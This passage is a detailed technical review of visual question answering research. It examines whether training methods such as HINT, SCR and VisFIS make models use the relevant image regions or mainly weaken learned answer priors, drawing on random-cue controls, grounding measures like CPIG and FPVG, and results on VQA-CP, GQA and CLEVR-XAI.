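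But the network calculates each score by passing a raw score through a sigmoid function, which maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The gap between the two raw scores shrinks from 4.4 to 2.7. If the content of a photograph moves the gap by 3 towards "yes", the model would answer "no" before fine-tuning and "yes" afterwards.

In this example, the image has the same effect on the raw scores before and after fine-tuning, but it decides the answer only afterwards, because the prior has become weaker. A model can therefore both forget the prior and rely more on the image, although Shrestha and colleagues present these as alternatives. Their experiments give strong evidence that the choice of regions does not cause the gain on VQA-CP, but weaker evidence about whether the fine-tuned models use the image more than UpDn did.

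The result with the regulariser shows that forgetting is enough for a gain of this size, but HINT and SCR could still reach the same score in a different way. Shrestha and colleagues did not report how often the model trained with the regulariser and those trained with HINT or SCR answer the same questions correctly, which would have been a useful check. They also give $\lambda$ as 1 in the main text and 2 in the appendix, and do not explain why they report the result after the eighth epoch.

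### Whether the cues changed what the models relied on

If the cues did not affect the model's sensitivities, human and random cues would give the same accuracy, and the comparison would provide little evidence about grounding. Shrestha and colleagues therefore measured the rank correlation between each model's sensitivities and the human importance scores on VQA-CP.

| Model | Correlation with human scores | VQA-CP, test |
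|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 0.011 | 40.1% |
| HINT, human cues | 0.102 | 48.2% |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 0.051 | 48.1% |
| HINT, variable random cues | 0.057 | 48.1% |
| HINT, irrelevant cues | −0.005 | 48.0% |
| Zero-answer regulariser on 1% | −0.105 | 48.9% |

The human cues brought HINT's sensitivities closer to the human scores than the other cues did, but this did not lead to higher accuracy. The regulariser produced the lowest correlation in the table and the highest accuracy.

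All these correlations are weak, however. If HINT had learned the irrelevant cues well, the correlation should have become clearly negative, but it stayed near zero. So the models being compared differ only a little in their sensitivities, and a method that changed those sensitivities much more might have raised accuracy. It is also unclear why random cues, which contain no information about the human maps, raised the correlation to about 0.05. Further training on the answers may have been responsible.

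For SCR, the correlation was 0.034 with human cues and 0.058 with irrelevant ones, the reverse of the expected order. This may not mean much, because SCR does not train the model to rank all the regions, so a correlation over all of them is a poor test of it.

Shrestha and colleagues also introduced a measure that looks only at the top of the ranking, "correctly predicted but improperly grounded" (CPIG). It takes the questions that a model answers correctly and finds the region to which the answer is most sensitive. The answer counts as improperly grounded if that region is not among the three that people consider most relevant:

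$$\mathrm{CPIG} = \frac{\text{correct answers with improper grounding}}{\text{all correct answers}} \times 100\%.$$

With human cues, CPIG was 70.24% for HINT and 80.22% for SCR, the lowest value for each method, so human cues helped the models find relevant regions. But the most influential region was a relevant one for only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's.

In one example, HINT models with irrelevant or random cues correctly answered "surfing" to "What is the swimmer doing?", although their most sensitive regions did not include the swimmer. In another, none of the versions, including the one with human cues, relied on a relevant region when it correctly said that a sport was tennis rather than volleyball. Shrestha and colleagues warn that anyone can find such examples for or against a model, so they wanted a measure over many questions.

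CPIG is quite strict. UpDn usually receives 36 regions per image, so a randomly chosen top region would be among the top three only 8% of the time. HINT's 30% is more than three times that. Object detectors also draw many overlapping boxes, and if four boxes cover the same bunch of bananas and the answer depends most on the fourth, CPIG counts the answer as improperly grounded. CPIG also has the same limits as other sensitivity measures, which FPVG, a later test, avoids by removing objects.

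### How much the equal scores prove

Shrestha and colleagues use significance tests to support their claim that the cues make no difference. They divided test questions into 5,000 subsets, averaged each subset's accuracy over the five runs, and used Welch's t-test to compare the 5,000 scores of one version with those of another. For both HINT and SCR, every comparison between two kinds of cue gave a p-value of at least 0.3, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

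A non-significant difference can mean that the test was too weak to detect a real one, but this test was probably fairly sensitive. If the subsets cover the whole test set, each has about 44 questions, and by a rough calculation the test could detect a difference of about 0.3 points in overall accuracy. HINT scored 0.2 points higher with human cues than with irrelevant ones, so a real advantage of much more than half a point is unlikely. The total gain was eight points.

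That calculation accounts only for chance in which questions are in the test set. Averaging the five runs first hides how much the scores vary between runs. Welch's test also treats the two sets of scores as independent samples, even though both versions answered the same questions. A paired test would be more sensitive and might find even 0.2 points significant. It would have been better to choose in advance how large a difference would matter and test whether the real one is smaller.

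The overall score also hides differences between question types, which are large for SCR. On "other" questions, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues, 46.4% with irrelevant ones and 45.1% with random ones. On yes/no questions the order was reversed, with scores of 70.3%, 73.4% and 74.7% respectively. SCR's overall scores are equal because these differences happen to cancel out. Both sets of random cues gave exactly 45.1% on "other" questions, so a chance result seems unlikely. The choice of regions therefore does make a difference for SCR.

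Still, this barely supports the claim that human cues improve grounding. UpDn scored 47.2% on "other" questions without any cues, so the human cues added 0.8 points, while the random ones lowered the score by 2.1. The zero-answer regulariser reached 47.8% without regions. It seems that random cues make SCR worse at these questions and that human cues mostly do not.

HINT's results on VQA v2 suggest the same. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points with human cues, but by 4.1 with irrelevant cues and about 5 with random ones. HINT's training accuracy on VQA-CP also fell about two points less with human cues than in the other versions. One would expect this if the marked regions contain evidence for the answer, because learning to rely on them would then interfere less with learning to answer. However, Shrestha and colleagues did not test these differences for significance, and SCR did no worse on VQA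 v2 with random cues than with human ones.

Shrestha and colleagues consider the fall in accuracy on VQA v2 further evidence of forgetting. Selvaraju and colleagues reported a small rise after fine-tuning on the full training set, and Shrestha and colleagues also found small improvements with the full set. When they used only the questions with cues, as in the VQA-CP experiments, accuracy fell continuously during fine-tuning. They regard this as the fairer comparison.

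Neither result isolates the effect of the HINT loss. Attention alignment produced a similar rise under the same conditions. The fall may come from training repeatedly on less than a tenth of the questions, which could make a model worse on the rest with any loss. Testing this would require fine-tuning on the same questions with the answer loss alone, which neither Shrestha and colleagues nor Wu and Mooney report. Wu and Mooney's lowest weight for the influence loss already gave 46.6% on VQA-CP.

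The missing comparison matters for VQA-CP too. Teney and colleagues point out that the answer frequencies of the questions with human annotations happen to be closer to those of the test set than the frequencies in the full training set are, and that nobody seemed to have investigated how much HINT and SCR benefit from this. If the benefit were large, the gain would come from the choice of fine-tuning questions and would be the same for all kinds of cue, as Shrestha and colleagues found. But the model would have learned a more useful prior instead of forgetting the old one.

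Two results suggest that this is not the main explanation, though it could still contribute. Attention alignment used the same maps as HINT but did not raise accuracy on VQA-CP. The zero-answer regulariser gained almost nine points on randomly chosen questions, which have no such advantage.

Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a model that was really using the image should improve on both the training and the test questions, but none of the methods did. They recommend that researchers always report both accuracies. A ten-point fall in training accuracy is hard to reconcile with a model that has become better at using images. But some loss would be normal, because UpDn's training score of 84.0% includes answers it got right only by following the prior. A model that stopped following the prior could lose some of those answers while relying more on the image.

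### An independent test with inverted cues

Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering*, repeated the part of the experiment that inverts the human scores with HINT and CSS-V, which creates additional training examples by masking important objects. They used the model from the last epoch each time, which avoids choosing the one that happens to do best on the test.

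HINT's accuracy on VQA-CP was 47.50% with human cues and 47.20% with inverted ones. CSS-V scored 57.91% and 58.05%, respectively. These results, from a separate research group, confirmed that inverted cues work about as well and extended the finding to another method. The group did not test random cues, and it reported one score per version without the variation between runs.

The cues did affect their measure of grounding. Han and colleagues counted an answer as correctly grounded if the human-marked regions were among the regions, at most four, that the model attended to most. They then subtracted the rate of correct grounding among wrong answers from the rate among right answers. The reasoning is that a model that depends on the image should tend to be right when it attends to the right place and wrong when it does not. If the two rates are equal, the model's attention has little to do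 with whether it answers correctly.

| Model | VQA-CP, test | Well grounded, right answers | Well grounded, wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.89% | 44.27% | 40.63% | 3.91 |
| HINT, human cues | 47.50% | 45.21% | 34.87% | 10.34 |
| HINT, inverted cues | 47.20% | 42.01% | 39.11% | 2.90 |
| CSS-V, human cues | 57.91% | 42.72% | 31.28% | 11.44 |
| CSS-V, inverted cues | 58.05% | 41.38% | 34.93% | 6.45 |

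(UpDn's two rates actually differ by 3.64, not by the 3.91 that Han and colleagues report.)

With human cues, HINT's difference rose from about 4 to 10. With inverted cues it fell slightly, even though accuracy was almost the same. Han and colleagues cite this as evidence that good accuracy does not guarantee good grounding, and it supports that claim well. It also suggests that HINT with human cues improves grounding somewhat, and that VQA-CP accuracy does not reflect the improvement. Shrestha and colleagues' correlations and CPIG values for HINT had suggested the same.

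The measure uses attention weights, which need not reflect what determines the answer. Han and colleagues chose the attention cut-off partly because it separated the methods best, so another cut-off might show smaller differences. A model can also attend to the right object and still answer wrongly because it recognises the object's properties poorly, as Chen and colleagues suspected of UpDn.

On VQA v2, HINT with inverted cues scored 60.33%, almost the same as in the earlier experiment. Han and colleagues list 63.38% for HINT with human cues, the same figure that Selvaraju and colleagues published after fine-tuning on the full training set. The three-point gap between the two scores may therefore be unrelated to the cues.

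Han and colleagues also tested directly whether penalising common answers is enough to raise accuracy. Each training step had two rounds. In the first, the model learned from the correct answers as usual. They then removed the answers it had scored as most likely from the list of correct answers and trained it again on the rest. This repeatedly penalises the model's most confident answers, right or wrong, much as the zero-answer regulariser does.

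UpDn gained only about two points on VQA-CP from this, reaching 42.12%. With LMH, a method that already uses a question-only model to correct for the prior, accuracy rose from 52.73% to 58.12% on VQA-CP but fell from 56.35% to 43.29% on VQA v2. Han and colleagues call this reliance on "inverse language bias", meaning that the model exploits the training frequencies by answering against them. The small gain for plain UpDn shows that not every penalty on confident answers produces the eight- or nine-point gains of HINT, SCR and the zero-answer regulariser.

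Their own method reduces the influence of the prior without using marked regions. In its simplest version, the first prediction comes from the answer frequencies for each question type, and UpDn then learns mainly from the questions where that prediction is wrong. It scored 48.27% on VQA-CP, slightly more than HINT, and lost only one point on VQA v2. Its grounding difference was 14.31, compared with 10.34 for HINT. By this measure, this way of weakening the prior improved grounding more than training on human-marked regions did.

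These comparisons are reliable only between versions of the same base model. S-MRL, another VQA model, had a difference of 14.62 before Han and colleagues applied any correction, and BAN had a difference of 0.14, although both were less accurate than UpDn on VQA-CP.

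## A combined training method tested against random regions

HINT and SCR gained as much from random regions as from human-marked ones, but another training method might still make real use of human cues. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) tried to build one in *VISFIS*. Their method, Visual Feature Importance Supervision (VisFIS), combines four training objectives based on human-marked regions. They repeated their experiments with random regions to check whether the gains disappeared.

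### The four objectives

HINT and SCR always show the model the whole image. VisFIS also trains it on images with some regions removed. It removes a region by replacing every number in the region's feature vector with −1. To decide what to remove, it classes regions as relevant if their human scores are above a threshold, which is 0.55 for VQA-HAT maps, and as irrelevant otherwise. In the photograph with scores of 0.9 for the bananas, 0.5 for the market stall and 0.1 for the shop sign, only the bananas are relevant.

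The sufficiency objective trains the model to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone. If $x_{\text{rel}}$ is the image with only those regions left and $y$ is the correct answer, the loss is

$$L_{\text{suff}} = -\ln p(y \mid x_{\text{rel}}).$$

The model receives the bananas without the stall and the sign, and the correct answer is "yellow". The loss is 0.69 if the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if it gives 0.9. A model that always answers "yellow" to questions about bananas would also have a low loss here.

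The uncertainty objective works against that. It removes the relevant regions, leaving $x_{\text{irr}}$, and trains the model to consider all $n$ possible answers equally likely:

$$L_{\text{unc}} = \sum_a \frac{1}{n} \ln \frac{1/n}{p(a \mid x_{\text{irr}})}.$$

If "yellow" and "green" were the only answers and the model gave them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 after seeing just the stall and the sign, the loss would be 0.22. It would be zero if both got 0.5. Equal probabilities are an odd target, because someone who couldn't see the bananas would still guess "yellow" and would certainly rule out "tennis". The objective therefore penalises reliance on the language prior directly, much as the zero-answer regulariser did.

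The invariance objective is meant to keep the answer the same when irrelevant regions change. Ying and colleagues first tried this literally, by comparing the model's predictions for the bananas alone with its predictions for the bananas plus a random choice of other regions. That version lowered accuracy slightly on both tests, so VisFIS instead penalises sensitivity to irrelevant regions:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \sum_{i\ \text{irrelevant}} |\hat{S}_i|.$$

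Here $\hat{S}_i$ is the correct answer's sensitivity to region $i$, scaled so that the squares of all the sensitivities add up to one. With the earlier sensitivities of 0.2 for the bananas, 0.6 for the stall and 0.1 for the sign, the loss is about 1.1. Swapping the values for the bananas and the stall would reduce it to about 0.5.

Finally, the alignment objective rewards plausibility, using the cosine similarity between the human scores $h$ and the sensitivities $S$:

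$$L_{\text{align}} = -\cos(h, S).$$

(The published formula has no minus sign, but minimising the cosine itself would make the two less similar.) In the example, the same swap would raise the cosine from 0.74 to 0.98.

The invariance and alignment losses depend only on the relative sizes of the sensitivities, so a model that hardly used the image could satisfy both. The sufficiency and uncertainty losses together are harder to satisfy without using the image, because the model has to give a confident answer when the bananas are visible and an uncertain one when they aren't, which it can't do from the question alone.

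VisFIS adds the four losses to the ordinary answer loss, all weighted equally for UpDn. It trains UpDn from scratch on every question instead of fine-tuning it on an annotated subset. This removes one complication of the HINT and SCR experiments, where the annotated questions happened to have more favourable answer frequencies.

### Two new splits with both kinds of test

VQA-CP has no in-distribution test, so Ying and colleagues made new splits, each with a development set for choosing settings and two tests, one that matches the training data and one that doesn't. They grouped questions by their first few words and randomly put 80% of each group on one side of the split and 20% on the other. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, call two of these splits GQA-CP-large and VQA-HAT-CP and describe the procedure as the one behind VQA-CP.

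But the answer frequencies change less than in VQA-CP. Suppose the data contain 1,000 "Is there a" questions with the answer "no" and 1,000 with the answer "yes". If 80% of the "no" questions and 20% of the "yes" questions go on the training side, a model that always says "no" scores 80% in-distribution and still scores 20% out-of-distribution.

GQA-CP-large has about 645,000 training questions and 161,000 in each test set. For most experiments, Ying and colleagues used 101,000 training questions and 20,000 per test set, with cues from GQA's annotations. VQA-HAT-CP has 36,000 training questions and 9,000 per test set, with cues from the deblurring task. For VQA-HAT-CP, they mainly report results on "other" questions, because yes/no scores are easy to raise without using the image.

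They split a third dataset, CLEVR-XAI, in the same way. It consists of computer-generated scenes of simple objects, with exact outlines of the objects needed to answer each question. It has 83,000 training questions, and they used it to choose all the method's settings.

### Accuracy on both tests

The table shows accuracy for UpDn in 2022, with 95% confidence intervals that account for random variation in both the test questions and the training runs. "Random subsets" is a version of the sufficiency objective that needs no labels. It removes different random regions each time and trains the model to answer anyway.

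| Test | Answers only | Random subsets | HINT | SCR | VisFIS | VisFIS, random regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI, in-distribution | 71.37 ± 0.57 | 71.72 ± 0.57 | 71.32 ± 0.58 | 71.48 ± 0.64 | 72.82 ± 0.56 | 69.70 ± 0.67 |
| CLEVR-XAI, out-of-distribution | 36.80 ± 1.00 | 39.08 ± 0.80 | 37.96 ± 1.00 | 37.31 ± 0.86 | 43.78 ± 1.11 | 33.28 ± 1.03 |
| GQA, in-distribution | 51.82 ± 0.62 | 51.59 ± 0.65 | 51.38 ± 0.62 | 51.54 ± 0.67 | 54.81 ± 0.61 | 49.82 ± 0.62 |
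| GQA, out-of-distribution | 31.80 ± 0.64 | 31.65 ± 0.82 | 31.99 ± 0.77 | 31.61 ± 0.78 | 34.88 ± 0.80 | 29.93 ± 0.89 |
| VQA-HAT, in-distribution | 37.53 ± 1.32 | 37.99 ± 1.35 | 36.93 ± 1.37 | 37.24 ± 1.32 | 38.75 ± 1.35 | 37.16 ± 1.30 |
| VQA-HAT, out-of-distribution | 28.76 ± 1.10 | 29.34 ± 1.03 | 27.38 ± 1.27 | 28.26 ± 1.15 | 31.21 ± 1.28 | 27.51 ± 1.17 |

VisFIS beat the better of the two label-free versions on all six tests, and every difference was significant at the 5% level. The smallest difference was 0.8 points, on the in-distribution VQA-HAT test. The intervals overlap there, but the difference can still be significant because both versions answered the same questions and so share much of the chance variation.

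VisFIS's in-distribution gains are its most persuasive result. On VQA-CP, HINT and SCR did better on the test but worse on their training questions, which suggested that they were mainly forgetting the prior. VisFIS improved on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. On GQA, it gained about three points on each, leaving the gap between them at 20 points, so the improvement there had little to do with the changed answer frequencies.

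HINT and SCR themselves showed no clear gain on the new splits. Leaving out the yes/no questions of VQA-HAT does not fully explain this, because HINT still scored 37.95% out-of-distribution with all question types included, against 38.95% for training on answers only. The way Ying and colleagues chose the weights of both losses probably also matters. They selected for in-distribution accuracy and ended up with 0.001, but a penalty strong enough to disrupt the prior would have lowered that accuracy.

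The size of the VisFIS gain depends a good deal on the data. The seven-point gain on CLEVR-XAI seems to be at the high end. On three other random splits of that dataset, Ying and colleagues found out-of-distribution gains of 2.4 to 3.4 points, and answers-only training scored 50–59% instead of 37%. With LXMERT on the original split, VisFIS raised accuracy from 86.91% to 87.39% in-distribution and from 73.76% to 74.83% out-of-distribution, where HINT came close at 74.56%.

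The benefit also shrinks with more training questions. Ying and colleagues found that the cues helped out-of-distribution accuracy on GQA most with 10,000 to 300,000 training questions. When Reich and Schultz later retrained UpDn on 580,000 questions with different visual features, VisFIS added less than a point.

These gains have to justify the work of labeling regions. That work is small when a program writes the questions, as in GQA and CLEVR-XAI, but VQA-HAT needed hundreds of workers, and its gain was the smallest. Switching from UpDn to LXMERT, which had the advantage of pre-training, raised out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI by 37 points without any region labels. For someone who only wants a more accurate model, labeling regions doesn't seem worth the effort.

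### Which gains survive random regions

With random regions, VisFIS scored below answers-only training on every test. The same happened with LXMERT, whose out-of-distribution score fell to 71.81%. So, unlike with HINT and SCR, the gain from the VisFIS losses depends on which regions they are given.

But a control that harms the model makes the human regions look more helpful than they are. With fixed random regions, the sufficiency objective may train the model in every epoch to answer "yellow" when shown only the shop sign. The model can learn to do this only by memorising the example or guessing from the question. Some of the 10.5-point gap between human and random regions on the out-of-distribution CLEVR-XAI test must therefore be damage from bad labels.

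The random-subsets version is a fairer comparison, because the regions change each time and the model can't learn a fixed wrong association. It achieved 2.3 points of the seven-point gain on that test, 0.6 of the 2.5-point gain on VQA-HAT, and none of the gain on GQA, so human cues seem to add something on all three datasets. But this version replaces only one of the four objectives. A label-free counterpart of the whole combination might have come closer to VisFIS, and Ying and colleagues did not test one. They also did not try inverted scores, as Shrestha and colleagues and Han and colleagues had.

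On CLEVR-XAI, they did test the objectives separately. They first trained UpDn with one objective at a time, then gave random regions to one objective while the other three kept the correct regions. For comparison, training on answers alone scored 71.37% in-distribution and 36.80% out-of-distribution, and the full method scored 72.82% and 43.78%.

| Objective | Used alone, in-dist. | Used alone, out-of-dist. | Full method with this one random, in-dist. | Full method with this one random, out-of-dist. |
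|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 71.87% | 40.91% | 69.93% | 36.70% |
| Uncertainty | 71.30% | 38.34% | 72.51% | 41.87% |
| Invariance | 71.41% | 38.88% | 72.59% | 44.20% |
| Alignment | 72.04% | 41.61% | 71.27% | 39.58% |

Ying and colleagues give no intervals for these versions. A reasonable guess is about half a point in-distribution and one point out-of-distribution, as in the main comparison.

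Using random regions in the sufficiency objective removed the entire gain. Using them in the alignment objective removed about four of the seven points, and in the uncertainty objective about two. The invariance objective worked just as well with random regions, so there is no sign that its effect depends on the human cues. Ying and colleagues do not report results for VisFIS without this objective, so it may help by reducing sensitivities in general, or it may contribute nothing to the combination.

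Alignment alone did surprisingly well, given that HINT also aligns sensitivities with human scores and reached only 37.96%. Unlike HINT, the alignment objective compares sizes instead of ranks, and its weight was a thousand times larger. In this experiment it also used expected gradients, which average the slope over many inputs between the image and a blank one. Any of these differences might explain the gap. A test of the alignment objective alone with random regions would have been very useful, because it would be the closest equivalent of the 2020 control.

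The gains also overlap. Used separately, the four objectives had out-of-distribution gains that add up to 12.5 points, but VisFIS, which combines them, gained only seven. Training with both alignment and sufficiency reached 41.63%, about the same as alignment alone.

### Plausible, faithful and correct

VisFIS does not make models' sensitivities or other importance scores look more human, although one might expect it to if it makes models attend to the right evidence. On CLEVR-XAI, the rank correlation between model and human importance scores fell from 0.29 with answers-only training to 0.23 with VisFIS. Alignment alone raised it to 0.37 but produced less accurate models than VisFIS. Across all their UpDn models on this dataset, Ying and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.14 (± 0.19) between average plausibility and accuracy.

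They suspected that plausibility matters only when the explanation is also faithful, and tested this on individual questions. For each answer they ranked the regions by importance to the model and then measured faithfulness in two ways, with the top 10%, 25% or 50% of regions:

- sufficiency, the fall in the answer's probability when the model sees only the top regions, which should be small;
- comprehensiveness, the fall when the top regions are missing, which should be large.

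Unlike the sufficiency objective, both measures use the regions that matter to the model, whether or not people marked them.

They sorted four million test predictions by faithfulness and fitted curves of accuracy against plausibility. Accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible when explanations were most faithful, but had essentially no relationship with plausibility when they were least faithful. The pattern was similar on GQA and VQA-HAT and with LXMERT, though weaker in some cases.

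This makes sense, because a model that really relied on the bananas is more likely to be right about their colour than one that relied on the sign. It also corrects the earlier practice of treating plausibility alone as a sign of good reasoning.

Ying and colleagues also suggest that VisFIS improves accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible, but the evidence for this is weaker. As they acknowledge, the relationship shown in the curves may not be causal, and an easy question could produce both a sensible map and a correct answer. The predictions also come from many models trained in different ways, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between models.

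The faithfulness measures also have problems. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yellow" a probability of 0.8 gets a perfect sufficiency score, because keeping only the top regions changes nothing. Only its comprehensiveness score of zero shows that it ignores the image. In *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023) found that this problem occurs in practice, since many of UpDn's answers with good sufficiency scores had poor comprehensiveness scores. They also found that some answers changed even though the probability of the original answer had fallen by less than one percentage point.

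### The choice of importance measure

The result also depends on the method used to decide which regions matter to the model. Ying and colleagues compared these methods on both faithfulness measures, using UpDn models trained on random subsets of regions so that inputs with missing regions would be familiar. The figures below are falls in probability, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the probability rose.

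| Importance measure | CLEVR-XAI, top regions only | CLEVR-XAI, top regions missing | GQA, top regions only | GQA, top regions missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1.2 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Sensitivity of the correct answer | 5.0 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 3.0 |
| Removing one region at a time | −5.0 | 14.3 | −3.3 | 9.3 |
| Keeping one region at a time | −5.2 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 7.8 |

On GQA, sensitivity was poor at identifying influential regions. Removing the regions it ranked highest lowered the probability by only three points, while removing those ranked highest by attention weights lowered it by eleven. Selvaraju and colleagues had found the opposite when they masked single regions, with gradient rankings matching the effects of masking much better than attention rankings did. The two tests measure different things, since removing a group of regions together reveals little about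 the order within it. The models were also trained differently.

Reich and colleagues found equally large differences when they tested how well several importance measures, applied to the same UpDn model, identified the relevant objects in GQA. On questions they had classified as well grounded using a separate test, the match was 60.9% for attention, 29.8% for removing one region at a time and 10.4% for a gradient-based measure. Whether the model appears to rely mostly on the relevant objects therefore depends on which measure is used.

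Ying and colleagues sensibly used the most faithful measure on each dataset to analyze correct answers. For training, simple sensitivity gave the best VisFIS accuracy on the CLEVR-XAI development set, but only by 0.1 points over expected gradients. A measure can evidently be good for training a model without being the best description of what the model does. They did not pursue attention weights after disappointing early trials.

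### Grounding or familiarity with missing regions

VisFIS trains on images in which many regions consist entirely of −1s, so a model might just learn to handle such images. Two results on CLEVR-XAI help distinguish this from grounding. The first is accuracy when only the relevant regions remain, which should be high for a grounded model. The second is the average probability of the model's preferred answer when only irrelevant regions remain, which should be low.

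| Training | Accuracy, relevant regions only | Confidence, irrelevant regions only |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 48.82% | 55.17% |
| Random subsets | 73.59% | 60.93% |
| Sufficiency alone | 76.94% | 81.42% |
| Uncertainty alone | 10.75% | 4.16% |
| VisFIS | 76.65% | 43.64% |

Most of the improvement in the first column comes from familiarity with missing regions. VisFIS raised accuracy by 28 points, but training on random subsets of regions raised it by 25 without any information about which regions are relevant. The low score of the model trained only on answers therefore reflects its unfamiliarity with missing regions more than which parts of a normal image it uses.

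The problem is clearest when the model is trained with the uncertainty objective alone. The model became almost completely unsure without the relevant regions, as intended, but it could hardly answer with them either. It seems to have learned to become unsure whenever anything is missing. Training with the sufficiency objective alone had the opposite effect, making the model more confident than before when the relevant regions were removed.

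Combining the objectives corrected both faults to some extent. VisFIS kept the high accuracy and was 17 points less confident without the relevant regions than the model trained on random subsets, which had also been trained on many images with missing regions. This is evidence that the VisFIS model distinguishes relevant from irrelevant regions, but it comes from altered images, and VisFIS trains the model for exactly this behaviour. Its confidence without any relevant object is also still high, at 44%.

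Familiarity can't explain the accuracy gains over random subsets, because those tests used complete images. The gains show that the model learned something from the labels that helps with ordinary questions. It may have learned better grounding or better recognition of objects and their properties, either of which would raise accuracy. Recognition could improve because the sufficiency objective gives the model many examples in which the relevant object appears alone.

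Ying and colleagues also tested whether scores on altered images predict out-of-distribution accuracy across many UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding the altered-image scores gave 0.852, so they do not recommend using these scores to predict how well a model will generalise. The scores could still be valid measures of grounding, since Reich and Schultz later found that UpDn and LXMERT answer many out-of-distribution questions correctly, including in GQA-CP-large, without relying on the relevant objects.

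## Perturbation tests of whether correct answers depend on the relevant region

Grounding measures that use attention weights or sensitivities, such as CPIG (the 2020 measure of improperly grounded answers), have the same faults as those quantities. Reich and colleagues therefore designed Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG), a test that removes objects from the model's input and checks whether its answer changes.

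### How FPVG classifies an answer

FPVG runs the model three times on each question. The first run includes all the detected objects, the second only the relevant ones and the third only irrelevant ones. If the answers are $a_{\text{all}}$, $a_{\text{rel}}$ and $a_{\text{irr}}$, the question counts as well grounded when

$$a_{\text{all}} = a_{\text{rel}} \quad \text{and} \quad a_{\text{all}} \neq a_{\text{irr}}.$$

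A model that relies on the bananas should keep its answer while they are visible and change it when they are not. A model that ignores the image always meets the first condition, so the second is essential. When Reich and colleagues dropped the second condition, UpDn's share of well-grounded questions on one test rose from 17.5% to 77.6%.

The test also records whether the original answer was correct, which gives four outcomes. Suppose a photograph shows green bananas on a market stall, and the question is "What color are the bananas?"

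| All objects | Bananas only | Everything except the bananas | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| green | green | yellow | Good grounding, correct answer |
| brown | brown | yellow | Good grounding, wrong answer |
| green | green | green | Bad grounding, correct answer |
| yellow | yellow | yellow | Bad grounding, wrong answer |

In the second row, the model relies on the bananas but misreads their colour. In the third, it may be getting "green" from the vegetables around them, and in the fourth it follows the language prior. An answer that changes when only the bananas are left also counts as badly grounded, because the model seems to have relied on something else.

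FPVG can miss real grounding. A model may correctly read the colour of ripe bananas from the image, then fall back on its prior when the bananas are removed. The prior also gives "yellow", so the answer doesn't change and FPVG classes it as badly grounded. On a yes/no question, even a blind guess would match the original answer about half the time.

FPVG can also make the opposite mistake and count an answer as well grounded when the model guessed it from prior knowledge. If the question is "What color is the fruit?", a model may need to see the bananas to identify the fruit, but then say "yellow" because bananas usually are, without using the color in the photograph.

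To check FPVG, Reich and colleagues compared the relevant objects with those that mattered most to UpDn according to other importance measures. The match was better on well-grounded questions than on badly grounded ones by 34 percentage points when they used attention weights, 14 points when they removed one object at a time, and only 2 points when they used a gradient-based measure.

### Symbolic systems and neural networks

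Reich and colleagues applied FPVG to several kinds of model on about 114,000 GQA questions. Two of the models are wholly or partly symbolic. VLR translates the question into a short program, such as finding the bananas and then reading off their colour. It then uses fixed rules to run the program on a list of detected objects and their properties. DFOL also processes the question separately from the image, but it learns from the training answers how to describe the image.

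MAC attends to the image in several steps. MMN is a transformer that follows a program predicted from the question, and OSCAR+ is a transformer with large-scale pre-training.

| Model | Accuracy | Well grounded | Correct and well grounded | Correct but badly grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2% | 22.6% | 15.4% | 43.8% |
| UpDn | 58.0% | 25.4% | 15.8% | 42.2% |
| UpDn with HINT | 58.0% | 26.0% | 16.3% | 41.6% |
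| MCAN | 65.8% | 26.4% | 20.2% | 45.6% |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0% | 26.4% | 20.4% | 49.6% |
| MMN | 68.2% | 28.2% | 21.9% | 46.3% |
| DFOL | 57.5% | 30.2% | 20.2% | 37.3% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 60.0% | 32.6% | 20.4% | 39.6% |
| VLR | 57.4% | 36.2% | 24.6% | 32.8% |

VLR had the best grounding and the lowest accuracy. OSCAR+ was the most accurate, but no better grounded than MCAN. Even VLR was well grounded on little more than a third of the questions, which is surprisingly low for a system whose rules look up the relevant object. Some of its other answers probably depended on the image but stayed the same by coincidence when the objects were removed.

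HINT added only 0.6 points to UpDn's grounding score, while VisFIS added 7.1. The VisFIS gain is the best evidence so far that human-marked regions can change what a model's answers depend on. However, VisFIS trains the model on images with missing regions and rewards nearly the same behaviour that FPVG tests. With only the relevant objects visible, accuracy was 63.7% with VisFIS and 58.5% for plain UpDn. With only irrelevant objects, it was 43.3% with VisFIS and 44.3% for plain UpDn. The improvement may therefore come more from practice at answering from a few relevant objects than from greater dependence on them.

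Changing the object detector had an equally large effect. With features from VinVL, the detector that OSCAR+ uses, plain UpDn was well grounded on 33.2% of questions. With the same features, OSCAR+ is thus about seven points less well grounded than UpDn, but five points more accurate.

### Grounding under changed answer frequencies

To test whether grounding matters more out of distribution, Reich and colleagues used the smaller of Ying and colleagues' two GQA splits. UpDn's accuracy was 51.4% in-distribution and 30.8% out-of-distribution, but its share of well-grounded questions was similar (17.5% and 19.3%). The drop in accuracy therefore did not happen because the model relied on the relevant objects less often.

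The next table gives the number of correct answers for every wrong one.

| Model | Well grounded, in-dist. | Well grounded, out-of-dist. | Badly grounded, in-dist. | Badly grounded, out-of-dist. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 1.35 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| UpDn with HINT | 1.36 | 0.85 | 1.11 | 0.43 |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 1.40 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| MMN | 1.91 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.57 |
| VLR | 1.91 | 2.12 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

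UpDn's ratio was 18% lower for badly grounded answers than for well-grounded ones in-distribution, and 44% lower out-of-distribution. The pattern was the same for the other models. Reich and colleagues conclude that grounding is more important when a model can't rely on familiar answer frequencies.

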